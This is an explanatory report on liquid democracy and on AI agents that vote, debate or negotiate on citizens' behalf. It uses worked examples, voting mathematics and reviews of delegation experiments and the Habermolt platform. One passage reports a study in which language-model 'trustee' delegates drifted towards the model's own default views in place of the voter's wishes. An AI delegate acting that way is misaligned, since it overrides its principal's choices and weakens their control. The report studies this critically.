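# What revocable vote delegation teaches about AI agents that act for citizens

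## How revocable delegation works and what an AI delegate does

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person may vote on every question directly or delegate their vote to someone else, and may change that choice at any time. It lies between direct democracy, where citizens decide each matter themselves, and representative democracy, where they elect people to decide for a fixed term. Political parties, associations and blockchain organisations have tried it. More recently, researchers have proposed that people could delegate to an AI agent, usually a language model with a record of a person's views, that votes, argues or negotiates for that person.

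In this report, the principal is the person for whom somebody acts, and the delegate is the human or AI that acts for them. The mandate is what the delegate may do, on which subjects and for how long.

### Six voters and a bridge

Suppose an association of six members, Ada, Ben, Chloe, Dan, Eva and Femi, must decide whether to close a bridge to cars.

Ada has little time for meetings, so she has named Eva as her delegate for everything and Ben as her delegate for transport. The narrower delegation takes precedence, so her vote on the bridge goes to Ben. LiquidFeedback, the best-known software for liquid democracy, works this way. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) describes its three levels of delegation: all questions, a subject area or a single issue.

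Ben does not plan to vote either. He has named Chloe as his delegate for transport, so he passes her two votes, his own and Ada's. This is transitive delegation, in which a delegate may pass received votes to another delegate. Dan has also named Chloe, and Femi has named Eva. Chloe and Eva vote in person.

A delegate's voting weight is the number of votes they cast, including their own. Chloe's weight is 4 (her own vote plus Ben's, Ada's and Dan's) and Eva's is 2. Chloe votes to close the bridge and Eva votes against, so the closure passes 4 to 2.

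Now Ben reads the traffic study, decides that Chloe is wrong, and votes against the closure himself. This is an override, in which the principal decides one matter personally and leaves the delegation in place for the rest. Chloe no longer casts Ben's vote or Ada's. Because Ada delegated to Ben, her vote also switches to oppose the closure, although she has done nothing. Chloe, Ben and Eva now have a weight of 2 each, and the closure fails by 4 to 2.

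Dan, meanwhile, has lost confidence in Chloe and moves his transport delegation to Eva. Ending a delegation or giving it to another delegate is called revocation. Chloe now has only her own vote, Ben still has 2, Eva has 3, and the closure fails by 5 votes to 1.

Override and revocation look much the same on the bridge question, but they differ on the next transport question, such as a new bus stop. Dan's revocation still applies there. Ben's override covered only the bridge, so his delegation to Chloe takes effect again and passes her Ada's vote along with his own.

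| | Chloe | Ben | Eva | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, delegations as first set | 4 | – | 2 | Closes, 4 to 2 |
| Bridge, after Ben's override | 2 | 2 | 2 | Stays open, 4 to 2 |
| Bridge, after Dan's revocation as well | 1 | 2 | 3 | Stays open, 5 to 1 |
| Bus stop, nobody acts further | 3 | – | 3 | A tie if Chloe and Eva disagree |

These are LiquidFeedback's rules, as Grossi and Nitsche (2025) describe them in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*. They call the override suspension. The software automatically suspends a delegation whenever the principal acts directly, but only for that activity on that issue, so Ben could have joined the discussion about the bridge and still left the vote to Chloe. Grossi and Nitsche argue that having to recall a delegation and renew it afterwards would be impractical and would defeat the purpose of sharing out the work.

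Transitive delegation can give one delegate many votes. Ben carried one vote besides his own, but at the end of a long chain he might carry hundreds. Swierczek (2012) points out in *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback* that anyone along a chain can break it and take many votes from the final delegate at once.

Chloe doesn't have to vote, but if she neither votes nor names a delegate, her own vote and those delegated to her go uncast. If she had named Ada as her delegate, the delegations would form a circle from Ada to Ben to Chloe and back to Ada. Grossi and Nitsche regard such circles as harmless because as soon as one member votes, that person also casts the others' votes. A few friends can therefore form a circle on purpose in case some of them forget to vote.

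### From transferable votes to tokens

The parts of this system developed separately over more than a century. Accounts usually start with *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884), a pamphlet by Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. Dodgson wanted to avoid wasted votes in districts that elect several members, so he let candidates pool the votes they received. In his example, a district fills five seats, and one candidate needs 10,001 votes to win while three together need 30,001. Candidate C has 15,000 votes, D has 8,001 and B has 7,500. Only C would win a seat alone, but their pooled 30,501 votes elect all three. Voters had no further say because their votes became the candidate's "absolute property", which is nearly the opposite of revocable delegation. Kling and colleagues also credit Dodgson with onward transfers from candidate to candidate,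 but Behrens (2017), in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, finds only a single step in the pamphlet, as do Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of the mathematical literature.

In the 1960s, economists began to imagine a computer in every home and moved the idea from candidates to voters. Gordon Tullock proposed in 1967 that each citizen either choose a representative, whose vote would be weighted by the number of people choosing them, or vote "by wire" while following the debate on a broadcast. His proposal did not let citizens choose different delegates for different subjects or take a vote back at once. James Miller's *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process* (1969) added much of this. It let citizens vote personally on the issues they cared about, appoint a proxy for the others, and withdraw the proxy "on a day-to-day or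 even an hour-to-hour basis" (quoted in Behrens). Miller thought instant recall would make representatives freer, because one who changed their mind about a policy could lose old supporters and gain new ones without waiting for an election.

In 1970, the economist Martin Shubik warned that politics might become too fast. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) recounts his fear that people who read and think about politics but don't belong to the political elite would have no time to influence others. He suggested putting every referendum to the public twice, at least six weeks apart. His concern also applies to AI agents, which can read a proposal and vote on it in seconds.

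Behrens traces the override to Rob Lanphier, who in 1995 proposed "stewards" whose vote a citizen could displace on a particular decision. He traces transitive delegation to Bryan Ford, around 2002. Behrens is one of the four developers who began writing LiquidFeedback in September 2009, so his history is an insider's, though he gives most of the credit to other people. According to LiquidFeedback's own history, the first user was the Berlin branch of the German Pirate Party, a young party built around internet freedom and open government, in January 2010. The national party adopted the software that May, according to Kling and colleagues, and DW's *Pirate democracy* (2010) reported the launch of its platform in August. Members voted under pseudonyms and could see how every other member had voted. This gave up the secret ballot but let principals check on their delegates. Much of the evidence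 on popular delegates comes from the resulting voting records.

Vote delegation then spread to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which often manage a fund or a piece of financial software. Members of a DAO make decisions by votes recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A member's voting power usually depends on how many digital tokens they hold. If Eva held ten tokens and the five others held one each, she would outvote all of them together even without any delegation.

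A DAO also records votes by address, not by person. An address is an account that its owner controls with a cryptographic key, and one person can open any number of them. This doesn't affect the result where votes follow tokens, because Eva's ten tokens carry ten votes whether she keeps them in one address or ten. But it makes counts of voters unreliable, since one person with ten addresses looks like ten voters. If each citizen's account carried one vote, a person with ten accounts would have ten votes, which is why Lanphier already saw proof of identity as the main obstacle to online voting. Evidence from DAOs can show how people behave when they can delegate and revoke at will, but it is a poor guide to how concentrated power would become in an electorate, because part of the concentration in DAOs was already present in the token holdings.

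### Software in the delegate's place

César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning, proposed putting AI in this position in 2018 and called the idea "augmented democracy". He started from the view that people have plenty of ways to communicate but too little attention for direct democracy. *Augmented Democracy* mentions Decide Madrid, which let residents decide on some 30 million euros of public investment in one round. Only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. In Chile, Senador Virtual had put senate bills to the public for more than a decade and still collected only a few thousand votes on each.

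Liquid democracy addresses that shortage by letting busy people delegate their votes to informed ones. Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a digital twin, a personal software model that predicts how its owner would vote on a bill. The twin would learn from questionnaires, corrections to its wrong predictions and, if the owner agreed, data such as reading habits and purchases. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch algorithms or withdraw their data at any time. Hidalgo wanted the first trials to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the software of the time was unsuitable.

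Language models have since made the idea testable. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds twins by training these models on the choices Brazilians made between policies from the 2022 presidential campaign. Each twin votes only for its owner, so nobody reaches Chloe's weight of 4. Influence can still become concentrated in a less visible way if thousands of twins run on the same model.

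Hidalgo's twin can either inform a decision or make it. An agent that advises might tell Ada that she would probably want the bridge closed, and why, but she still casts the vote, whereas an agent that acts casts it for her. Many designs fall in between. If an agent's recommendation takes effect unless Ada objects within three days, the agent acts and Ada has a veto, even if the interface labels the agent an advisor. Parazzoli and Monge (2026), in *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, propose sorting such cases by who starts the action and how far the agent goes before it checks back with a human, which works better than relying on labels. They also point out that when a citizen's agent files something with a public office, the office cannot tell whether the citizen meant it.

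### Habermolt, step by step

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in debates for their users, is already running. The paper *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) documents the site's design, including its prompts, and reports 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions at the time of writing.

The process begins with an interview, in which the user chats with the agent. The agent is instructed to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and learn the person's values without interrogating them. It then uses the chat to write a memory, a free-text document about the user. The agent decides what to record, and it uses the same document in every later debate, whatever the subject.

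The user then sets a "heartbeat", which is how often the agent checks the open debates. The agent joins a debate if it judges that its memory of the user is sufficient for that debate. Users need not be present, or even know that their agent has joined. They can also send the agent into a particular debate, in which case it first interviews them on the topic.

Once in a debate, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name. The prompt requires a clear position in the first sentence and no hedging. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should write that the user has no clear position. It is unclear how far these opinions are the user's own, since those written from memory alone are more alike than those written after an interview on the topic.

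Next, agents can read all the opinions and propose a statement that they expect most participants to accept. Each agent ranks all the proposed statements from best to worst according to its user's values. The platform then picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time and counts how many rankings put one above the other. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. If the victories form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link each pair.

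A debate has no rounds and stays open unless its creator closes it. When somebody adds a statement late, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recomputes the winner. The statement stays there until the agents next run and move it. Users can edit the memory, the opinion and the ranking, ask the agent for a rewrite, or withdraw an opinion, but few ever revise anything. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a second language model rates most likely to misrepresent them.

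Compared with the six voters' delegations, Habermolt's heartbeat gives the agent a very wide mandate. It covers all subjects and has no expiry, so it continues even if the user never renews it. Editing one opinion resembles Ben's override, while editing the memory changes how the agent acts in every later debate. The larger difference is who decides what to delegate. Ada chose to delegate transport and chose Ben for it, whereas a Habermolt user chooses an interval and the agent decides where it has enough information to speak.

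### Wishes, interests and real control

Suppose Ada's agent knows that she likes driving over the bridge and that she has asthma. Should it vote as she would, or for what would be good for her? Political theorists distinguish between a delegate in the narrow sense, who follows the wishes of the people represented, and a trustee, who pursues their interests as the trustee understands them. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his industry. The natural measure of a delegate in the narrow sense is fidelity, meaning how closely the delegate's choices match those the principal would have made, whereas a trustee may deliberately depart from those choices.

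Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, turned the distinction into an experiment. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote biographies for a hundred imaginary Americans. In the delegate condition, language models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, they estimated how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six consecutive five-year periods. In one version of the test the scores were added up as

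U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the vote went to the option with the higher total. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Take invented scores for Ada: 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 70 if the bridge closes, and 60, 55, 50, 50, 50, 50 if it stays open. With α at 1 the totals are 360 and 315, and the trustee votes to close. With α at 0.2 they are about 53 and 73, and it votes to keep the bridge open. Nothing about Ada has changed between the two votes. Whoever sets α has decided for her.

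On contested policies, trustees that gave the long term heavy weight moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. Agreement with that default rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o, both since superseded. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent of the imaginary voters. On questions where experts largely agree, the same shift brought votes closer to the experts' views, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent of voters to nearly all. Fulay and colleagues read these results as a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' defaults already matched the experts on the expert questions, so a drift towards the defaults would by itself produce both results. And since the voters were invented, nobody can check which vote would have served them. The experiment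 does make it plausible that when a designer leaves room for judgment, the model's own leanings determine a good part of that judgment.

This distinction affects what a principal can do about a bad delegate. A vote Ada disagrees with is evidence of a fault if the agent is supposed to follow her wishes. But a trustee may cast that same vote in her interest, and she needs to know a good deal about bridges and lungs to tell whether it did.

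A principal who can revoke her delegation may still not be in charge. She has real control when she can learn what was done in her name, judge it, and change it in time for the change to matter. "Real control" is not an established term, but this report uses it as a working definition to test very different kinds of schemes. Low and colleagues similarly want the human to be able to inspect and correct what the agent said. This report adds the requirements that she can judge what was done and change it in time.

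Each condition can fail while the others hold. Ada could look up Ben's vote in a public register but not know whether he was right about the traffic. She could also understand the issue fully but hear of his vote only after the count. Habermolt's weekly email suits a debate that stays open, because a correction made on the seventh day still changes the ranking, but the same email would reach her too late for a binding vote that closes after three days.

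## Deciding whether to delegate a vote

Ada delegates transport questions to Ben because he knows more about them than she does. If hers were the only vote, delegating it would improve the decision. In a group it may not, because the accuracy of a majority vote depends partly on how many people judge separately, and each delegation reduces that number by one.

Accuracy can be a test for delegating a vote only when the question has a right answer. "Will closing the bridge reduce traffic in the centre?" has one, even if nobody knows it on the day of the vote. Delegation needs a different test for questions without a right answer, such as "Is cleaner air worth a longer drive?"

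### When a majority beats an expert

Suppose five people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. They judge independently, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are right, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each of 15 people is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. The theorem also shows that a majority does worse than its individual members when each is wrong more often than right. If each of 15 people is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 21% of the time.

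Suppose an outside expert who is right 70% of the time offers to decide for everyone. Accepting would raise the accuracy of the group of five from 68% to 70%, but lower that of the group of 15 by nine percentage points. Even a group of seven would do slightly better by voting, since its majority is right 71% of the time.

The expert is usually a member of the group, which weakens the case for handing over every vote. If one of the five is right 70% of the time and the other four 60%, and all of them vote, the majority is right 71.7% of the time. If one of the four delegates to the expert, the figure rises to 72.0%. If a second person also delegates, the expert holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so the figure drops to 70%.

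Nitzan and Paroush explained this pattern in 1982 by working out how much weight each voter should have. For independent voters, the best weight is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. That comes to 0.85 for the expert and 0.41 for the others, so the expert should have slightly more than twice the weight of an ordinary voter, whatever the size of the group. One delegation brings the expert almost exactly to this weight. A second takes them past it, and a popular delegate soon holds far more votes than their knowledge justifies.

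It also matters who delegates. If one of the four is guessing, the five are right 68.4% of the time when all vote, and 72.0% when the guesser delegates to the expert. Delegation helps most when only a few people delegate and they are the least accurate voters.

### Two experiments on how much people delegate

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested whether people delegate that sparingly. A 2022 version, *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, lists Campbell first. The economists first considered groups with known experts and at least two other voters, whose accuracy ranges from a coin flip up to the experts' level. They proved that some pattern of delegation always beats having everyone vote, and that nobody in it would gain by acting differently. Abstention has no such guarantee, although in many groups it does as well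 as delegation or better.

The laboratory experiment followed the theory closely. Its 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College who took part over Zoom, chose between a green and a purple box, one of which held a prize. Each received a hint and knew its reliability, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Experts had to vote. Non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert in some rounds, and vote or abstain in other rounds. Groups of five had one expert and groups of 15 had three. The calculated accuracies and the shares of non-experts who should delegate or abstain were as follows.

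| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% (21.5% delegate) | 84.3% (16% delegate) |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% (40% abstain) | 84.9% (40% abstain) |
| Only the experts vote | 70.0% | 78.4% |

Even perfect delegation would have added little more than one percentage point. To achieve that gain, people in groups of five should have delegated only when their hint was less than about 54% reliable. They delegated two to three times as often as they should have, and three and a half times as often in the worst case. People who could abstain instead did so at close to the best rate. Delegation and abstention rates differed most among participants with good hints. In groups of five, 37% of those whose hint was at least 65% reliable delegated, but only 9% abstained when offered that option instead. In groups of 15, the figures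 were 27% and 13%.

The second experiment removed the exact percentages, because voters outside a laboratory seldom know how reliable they are. Mooers and colleagues recruited 550 people online and showed them 300 moving dots for one second. Either 5% or 3% of the dots, depending on the group, drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. Participants said which way the dots were drifting. Half then chose whether to vote or delegate, and the other half chose whether to vote or abstain. Groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the top fifth by recent performance, and participants did not learn how good those experts were.

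Participants estimated their own accuracy well but overestimated the experts'. In the easier version, they believed they were right 58% of the time and were actually right 59% of the time. They believed the experts were right 71% of the time, but the actual figure was 63%. In the harder version, they put the experts at 70%, but the actual figure was 59%. Participants delegated more than twice as often as others abstained in groups of five, and 60% more often in groups of 15. The economists could not calculate a best rate here because they did not know what each person believed at each decision, so the claim that people delegated "too often" strictly applies only to the laboratory.

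Group accuracy in the dot task rose from about 65% with five members to between 90% and 95% with 125, and universal voting did best at every size. In the laboratory, delegation did worse than universal voting in three of four comparisons, while abstention matched or slightly beat it. None of the laboratory differences was statistically significant, because the rules usually produced the same decision. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled the participants' real choices to create 100,000 artificial repetitions of each experiment. In each repetition, they looked only at decisions where two rules disagreed and checked which rule was right more often. The table gives the share of repetitions in which that was universal voting.

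| | Against delegation | Against abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, group of 125 | 95% | 48% |

These percentages make the harm look larger than it was. In laboratory groups of five, universal voting was right in about 54% of the disputed decisions and delegation in 46%, but only about a quarter of all decisions were disputed. Delegation therefore lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points overall. Still, it never did better than universal voting, even though the organisers had identified genuine experts in advance, which few real electorates have done for them.

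Mooers and colleagues suspect that people delegate so much because they compare themselves only with the expert. Someone whose hint is 60% accurate delegates to an expert who is 70% accurate, which would be right if they were the only two voters, but doesn't consider that others are making the same comparison. Being asked about abstaining seems to bring the others to mind, because people naturally wonder who will vote instead. This explanation is a conjecture. However, participants learned how many people had delegated after each laboratory round that used delegation, and it hardly affected what they did next, so showing a count on the screen may not solve the problem.

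### Can people delegate well without a coordinator?

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any rule for delegating is safe if people follow it on their own. They generously assumed that people delegate only to acquaintances who really are better informed. They call a rule local if each voter can apply it knowing only who their acquaintances are and which of them are better informed. Delegating to a random better-informed acquaintance is a local rule, but delegating unless the acquaintance already has fifty votes is not, because it also depends on how many votes the acquaintance has.

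They proved that no local rule meets two modest requirements. The first, positive gain, is that the rule should beat direct voting by a fixed margin in some large groups. The second, do no harm, is that it should not do noticeably worse than direct voting in any large group.

Their simplest example is a star-shaped network. The person in the middle is right 80% of the time, and everyone else knows only that person and is right two-thirds of the time. If 15 people who are each right two-thirds of the time vote directly, the majority is right 91% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If everyone delegates to the person in the middle, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it becomes.

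A more sophisticated local rule might refuse to delegate in a star, but the proof covers such rules too. Any rule that ever improves on direct voting must make some voter delegate, for example one who knows ten people and finds two of them better informed. Kahng and colleagues then build a network where a great many voters are in that position, and all of them find the same two people better informed. They add unconnected voters, in numbers chosen so that direct voting is almost sure to succeed but a correct majority needs some of the votes delegated to the two, so the group is wrong if both of them are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, both are wrong in 4% of cases, and adding more voters never reduces that rate.

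The proof establishes that bad networks exist but doesn't show that they are common. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) identifies classes of network in which simple local rules do beat direct voting, including those where everyone knows everyone and those where nobody has more than a fixed number of acquaintances. In these networks no member is much better connected than the others, which is true of few political parties or online forums. Kahng and colleagues offer another solution, a central cap on the votes one delegate can receive, but this requires someone to administer the cap.

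The main reply began as a theoretical paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (2021), by a team that included Procaccia, one of the three who had proved the impossibility. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, added experiments. They drop the fixed network and let anyone delegate to anyone, with probabilities that depend on how competent the two people are. Delegation then does no harm in a large electorate if it meets two conditions:

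- The largest voting weight grows more slowly than the electorate.
- Delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by some fixed amount.

Delegation can move votes to more competent people even when voters behave in fairly ordinary ways. In one model, people are more likely to delegate the less they know, and they pick their delegates completely at random. This still raises the average competence behind each vote, because those who keep voting tend to be more competent. In this model, the most votes any one person holds grows only with the logarithm of the electorate's size, which doubles between a thousand voters and a million.

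Delegation improves on direct voting only under narrow conditions. In a large electorate whose average voter is right more than half the time, direct voting is already almost certain to be right, so delegation can at best match it. Berinsky and colleagues prove a large gain when the average voter is right less than half the time and delegation lifts the average above half. Mooers and colleagues object that people who knew they were usually wrong could vote the other way. That is true, but people may not know they are usually wrong. In the dot experiment, 9% of participants in the easier version and 12% in the harder one did worse than chance over 120 attempts.

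To see how people delegate in practice, Berinsky and colleagues ran six experiments with 168 people in classrooms, company workshops and similar settings where participants knew one another. Each topic had eight yes-or-no questions, such as which country a landmark is in or who would win the next football matches. Participants heard the topic and then chose whether to answer the questions themselves or name a delegate from the group. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare voting with and without delegation for the same people.

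Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 choices, or 46%. Less competent people delegated more, though the link was loose. According to the fitted curve, people who were right half the time delegated in about 57% of cases, compared with about 35% for people who were right nine times out of ten. Votes also tended to move towards more competent people. About 5% of those who voted directly had received five or more delegations. A single person collected more than half of the votes in only one of the 32 experiments the researchers examined.

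Berinsky and colleagues conclude that liquid democracy will typically do well, but their experiments support the claim about concentration better than the claim about accuracy. Mooers and colleagues point out that in these experiments, groups with delegation did not answer significantly more questions correctly than groups without it, and the largest group had only 50 members. The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since people delegated often in both. In the classrooms, people could choose any acquaintance and the votes scattered, while in the laboratory every delegated vote went to the same fifth of the group. The results seem to depend more on how many different delegates people choose than on how often they delegate.

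### When the delegate is an AI that knows more

A language model may well know more about traffic forecasting than anyone in Ada's association. Mooers and colleagues give an example of such a gap, where one of five voters is right 90% of the time and the others 60% on average. If all five vote, the majority is right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% if the expert decides alone. For a small group with a factual question and a far better-informed delegate, full delegation is the right choice.

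About 41 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time can match that delegate by majority vote, and 101 do much better. Combining the delegate with independent voters works best. The weighting rule above gives a delegate that is right 90% of the time the weight of about 5.4 ordinary votes. If five people delegate to the AI and 41 others vote for themselves, the group is right about 95% of the time, while the AI alone and the 41 alone are each right about 90% of the time. If everyone delegates to the AI, the group loses the information its voters could have added, even if the AI is more accurate than any of them.

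These calculations overstate the majority's accuracy, though, because they assume that people vote independently. Suppose 15 people get their opinions about the bridge from three newspapers, five readers to each, and always agree with their paper. Their 15 votes then reflect only three independent judgements, and the majority is right 65% of the time, not 79%. An expert who is right 70% of the time would do better, so voters who already think alike have less to lose by delegating. Berinsky and colleagues concede that independent voting is unrealistic, and every result in this section depends on that assumption.

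An AI delegate can preserve some of the variety if it starts from what its principal knows. Ada crosses the bridge every morning and has seen where the queues form, so an agent that asks her about this before voting brings a new observation to the decision. If a thousand agents run on the same model and rely only on general knowledge, they may add little more than a single judgement.

Nobody in these experiments delegated to software, so we don't know whether people would overrate it as they overrated those who did best at the dot task. Publishing each AI delegate's record on past questions would help people avoid overrating it, but would not be enough to prevent excessive delegation, because the laboratory participants knew exactly how reliable the experts were and still delegated too much.

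### When there is no right answer

Suppose everyone in the association accepts the same traffic forecast, but they still disagree because Ada cares most about the air and Eva about getting to work. Neither of them is making a mistake. If Ada delegates to someone who knows more but has different priorities, her vote will represent her less well without being more accurate. In this case, she should judge a delegate by how faithfully he follows her priorities.

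A like-minded delegate can represent a busy person better than her own rushed vote would. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) describe a model by Green-Armytage that places voters' true positions on a line and treats their votes as imperfect attempts to express them. The loss is the squared distance between vote and position. If Ada's considered position is 40 but she would vote 55 after a hurried look at the proposal, her loss is 225. If she delegates to somebody who votes 45, it is 25. When choosing a delegate, she should therefore look for shared priorities first and expertise second.

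Mooers and colleagues also tried a small example in which three voters, one of them an expert, had differing preferences. On average, delegation and abstention served the voters equally well, but those who disagreed with the expert preferred abstention, because they keep some influence when the expert's supporters abstain and are outvoted when those supporters delegate to the expert.

Most real proposals mix facts and values. Ada could ask an AI agent to estimate how closing the bridge would affect traffic and air quality, then decide for herself whether the trade-off is worth it. If she delegates the whole question, she also delegates that value judgment, and she may not notice. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, the weight given to future years looked like a technical setting, but it could reverse a vote.

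### May a vote be transferred at all?

Some people object to delegation however accurate or faithful it is, because they think only the person who holds a vote should cast it. Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people cannot hand over its will to representatives. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that a vote is a trust the citizen holds for the public, much like a juror's verdict. Jurors who find the evidence tedious may not send a substitute, even a more capable one.

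Delegation also means that some people will cast many votes and others none, which is hard to reconcile with political equality. People could also buy or extort delegations. Berinsky and colleagues note that current systems let every member see who delegates to whom, which helps people choose a delegate but could also expose them to coercion.

Defenders answer that people who don't vote lose their say anyway. If one of five members stays home, each remaining vote counts for a quarter of the result instead of a fifth, so her absence strengthens all the others, including those she disagrees with. Delegation at least lets her choose whom she strengthens. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) presents delegation as a way to come close to direct democracy when time and attention are short. DAOs provide some support for this, since holders of few tokens are more likely to delegate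 than holders of many, according to PolicyEd. A principal who can take her vote back tomorrow also hasn't given it away in the sense that troubled Rousseau. Britain, France and the Netherlands already let voters who can't attend appoint a proxy, although the proxy is supposed to vote as instructed.

This reply is convincing for people who would otherwise not vote, but not for those who would have voted and now delegate because it is easy. The laboratory results suggest there are many of the latter. With equally good hints, far more people delegated than abstained, so some of those who delegated would otherwise have voted. However, voting in the laboratory took no effort. In a real referendum, where it takes an evening of reading, more of the delegators might be people who would otherwise have stayed away. A pilot scheme could test this by comparing the number of direct voters before and after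 delegation becomes available.

If each AI agent votes only for its own principal, nobody visibly casts more votes than anyone else, so the complaint about equality loses some of its force. Mill's complaint becomes stronger, because when Ada delegates to Ben, at least one citizen considers the question, but if everyone delegates to an agent, possibly none does. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) raises a related fear that AI will make citizens' initiatives easy and frequent while weakening the public discussion that makes them legitimate. He would rather see AI support deliberation than automate the vote. Accuracy figures can't settle this disagreement, because somebody who thinks citizens owe each other their own judgement will not accept a better result as a substitute.

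### Abstaining, taking advice or delegating

Enthusiasts for delegation pay too little attention to abstaining on factual questions. Take a group of 15 in which one member is right 70% of the time, eight are right 60% of the time and six are guessing. If everyone votes, the majority is right 70% of the time. If the six guessers all delegate to the expert, the majority is right about as often, because the expert's seven votes almost always decide the outcome. If the six abstain, it is right 76% of the time, because abstaining removes the guesses without concentrating votes in one person. Delegation can do better in a very small group or when hardly anyone else delegates, so a principal needs to know how many votes her delegate already has before adding hers.

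On a question of values, a voter who cares about the result does better to delegate to someone like-minded than to abstain. Abstaining omits a preference that nobody else can supply.

Advice leaves the vote with the principal, but its effect depends on what the adviser provides. If an AI agent only tells people how to vote and they all obey, the group is exactly as accurate as the agent, just as if everyone had delegated to it. If the agent supplies facts that people weigh for themselves, it can improve the group's accuracy much more. For example, raising the accuracy of each of 15 voters from 60% to 65% raises the accuracy of their majority from 79% to 89%, provided their mistakes remain independent. But weighing facts takes time, and Ada delegated to save time.

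A scheme for AI delegates should therefore let citizens vote, delegate or abstain on each question, and should not make delegation the default. On the bridge question, Ada could sensibly let the agent explain the forecast and then vote herself on whether the closure is worth it. If she has no time for that, she can delegate to an agent that knows her priorities. On a purely technical question where she would only be guessing and thousands have already chosen the same delegate, she helps the group more by abstaining.

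## Choosing and instructing an AI delegate

Ada wants a delegate with her priorities to cast the votes she has no time for. She can look for a like-minded person or have an AI agent tailored to her. Either way, she needs evidence that the delegate would vote as she would, but people often seem to choose human delegates without such evidence.

### How well people match themselves to human delegates

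Kling and colleagues used the German Pirate Party's voting records to measure how often members had agreed with their delegates before delegating to them. On proposals where both had voted, they had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random. Kling and colleagues conclude that shared opinions were not the main reason for delegating, and that delegates acted with a good deal of freedom.

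People may have chosen delegates for something other than similar views, such as diligence. The median member who received delegations had voted on 64 issues, compared with 42 for the median member who gave one. Average agreement across many votes can also hide closer agreement on the subject being delegated. If Ada agrees with Ben only about transport, it is still sensible for her to delegate her transport votes to him.

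In DAOs, token holders often pick a delegate from a list. Tally, a website that many DAOs use for this, sorts delegates by voting power, by number of delegations received, or at random, so holders can't tell from the order what a delegate believes. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, set out to compare holders' interests with their delegates' behaviour. They collected discussions from 14 DAO forums and matched usernames to Tally accounts. After discarding 2,067 doubtful matches, they had 391 addresses, whose owners had written 15,259 posts about 3,981 proposals. They used a small OpenAI model to reduce each post to keywords and a clustering program to sort the people into five groups by topic: finance, governance, lending and trading, the running of one DAO, and new technology.

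Messias and Ide state that delegations are "frequently misaligned" with what token holders care about. This may be true, but they give no figure for how often holders' interests differed from those of their chosen delegates. The 391 people they studied came from Tally's directory of delegates, so we learn little about the many holders who never post. The reported sizes of four of the five groups add up to 391, which leaves nobody in the fifth. People with the same interests can also want opposite things, as when two members who write constantly about the treasury disagree about whether to spend it.

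Their proposal is more useful than their measurement. They point to Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares a voter's answers on current issues with the positions of the parties. A delegation platform could similarly show Ada how often she and Ben have agreed on transport before she gives him her vote.

### Fitting an agent to a person

A designer can fit an AI delegate to Ada, so she doesn't have to find one that already agrees with her. The simpler method is prompting, in which everyone's agent runs on the same model but receives a different description of the person it represents, drawn from an interview, a questionnaire or a list of past choices. Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself by training it further on examples of people's choices. Designers can combine the two methods.

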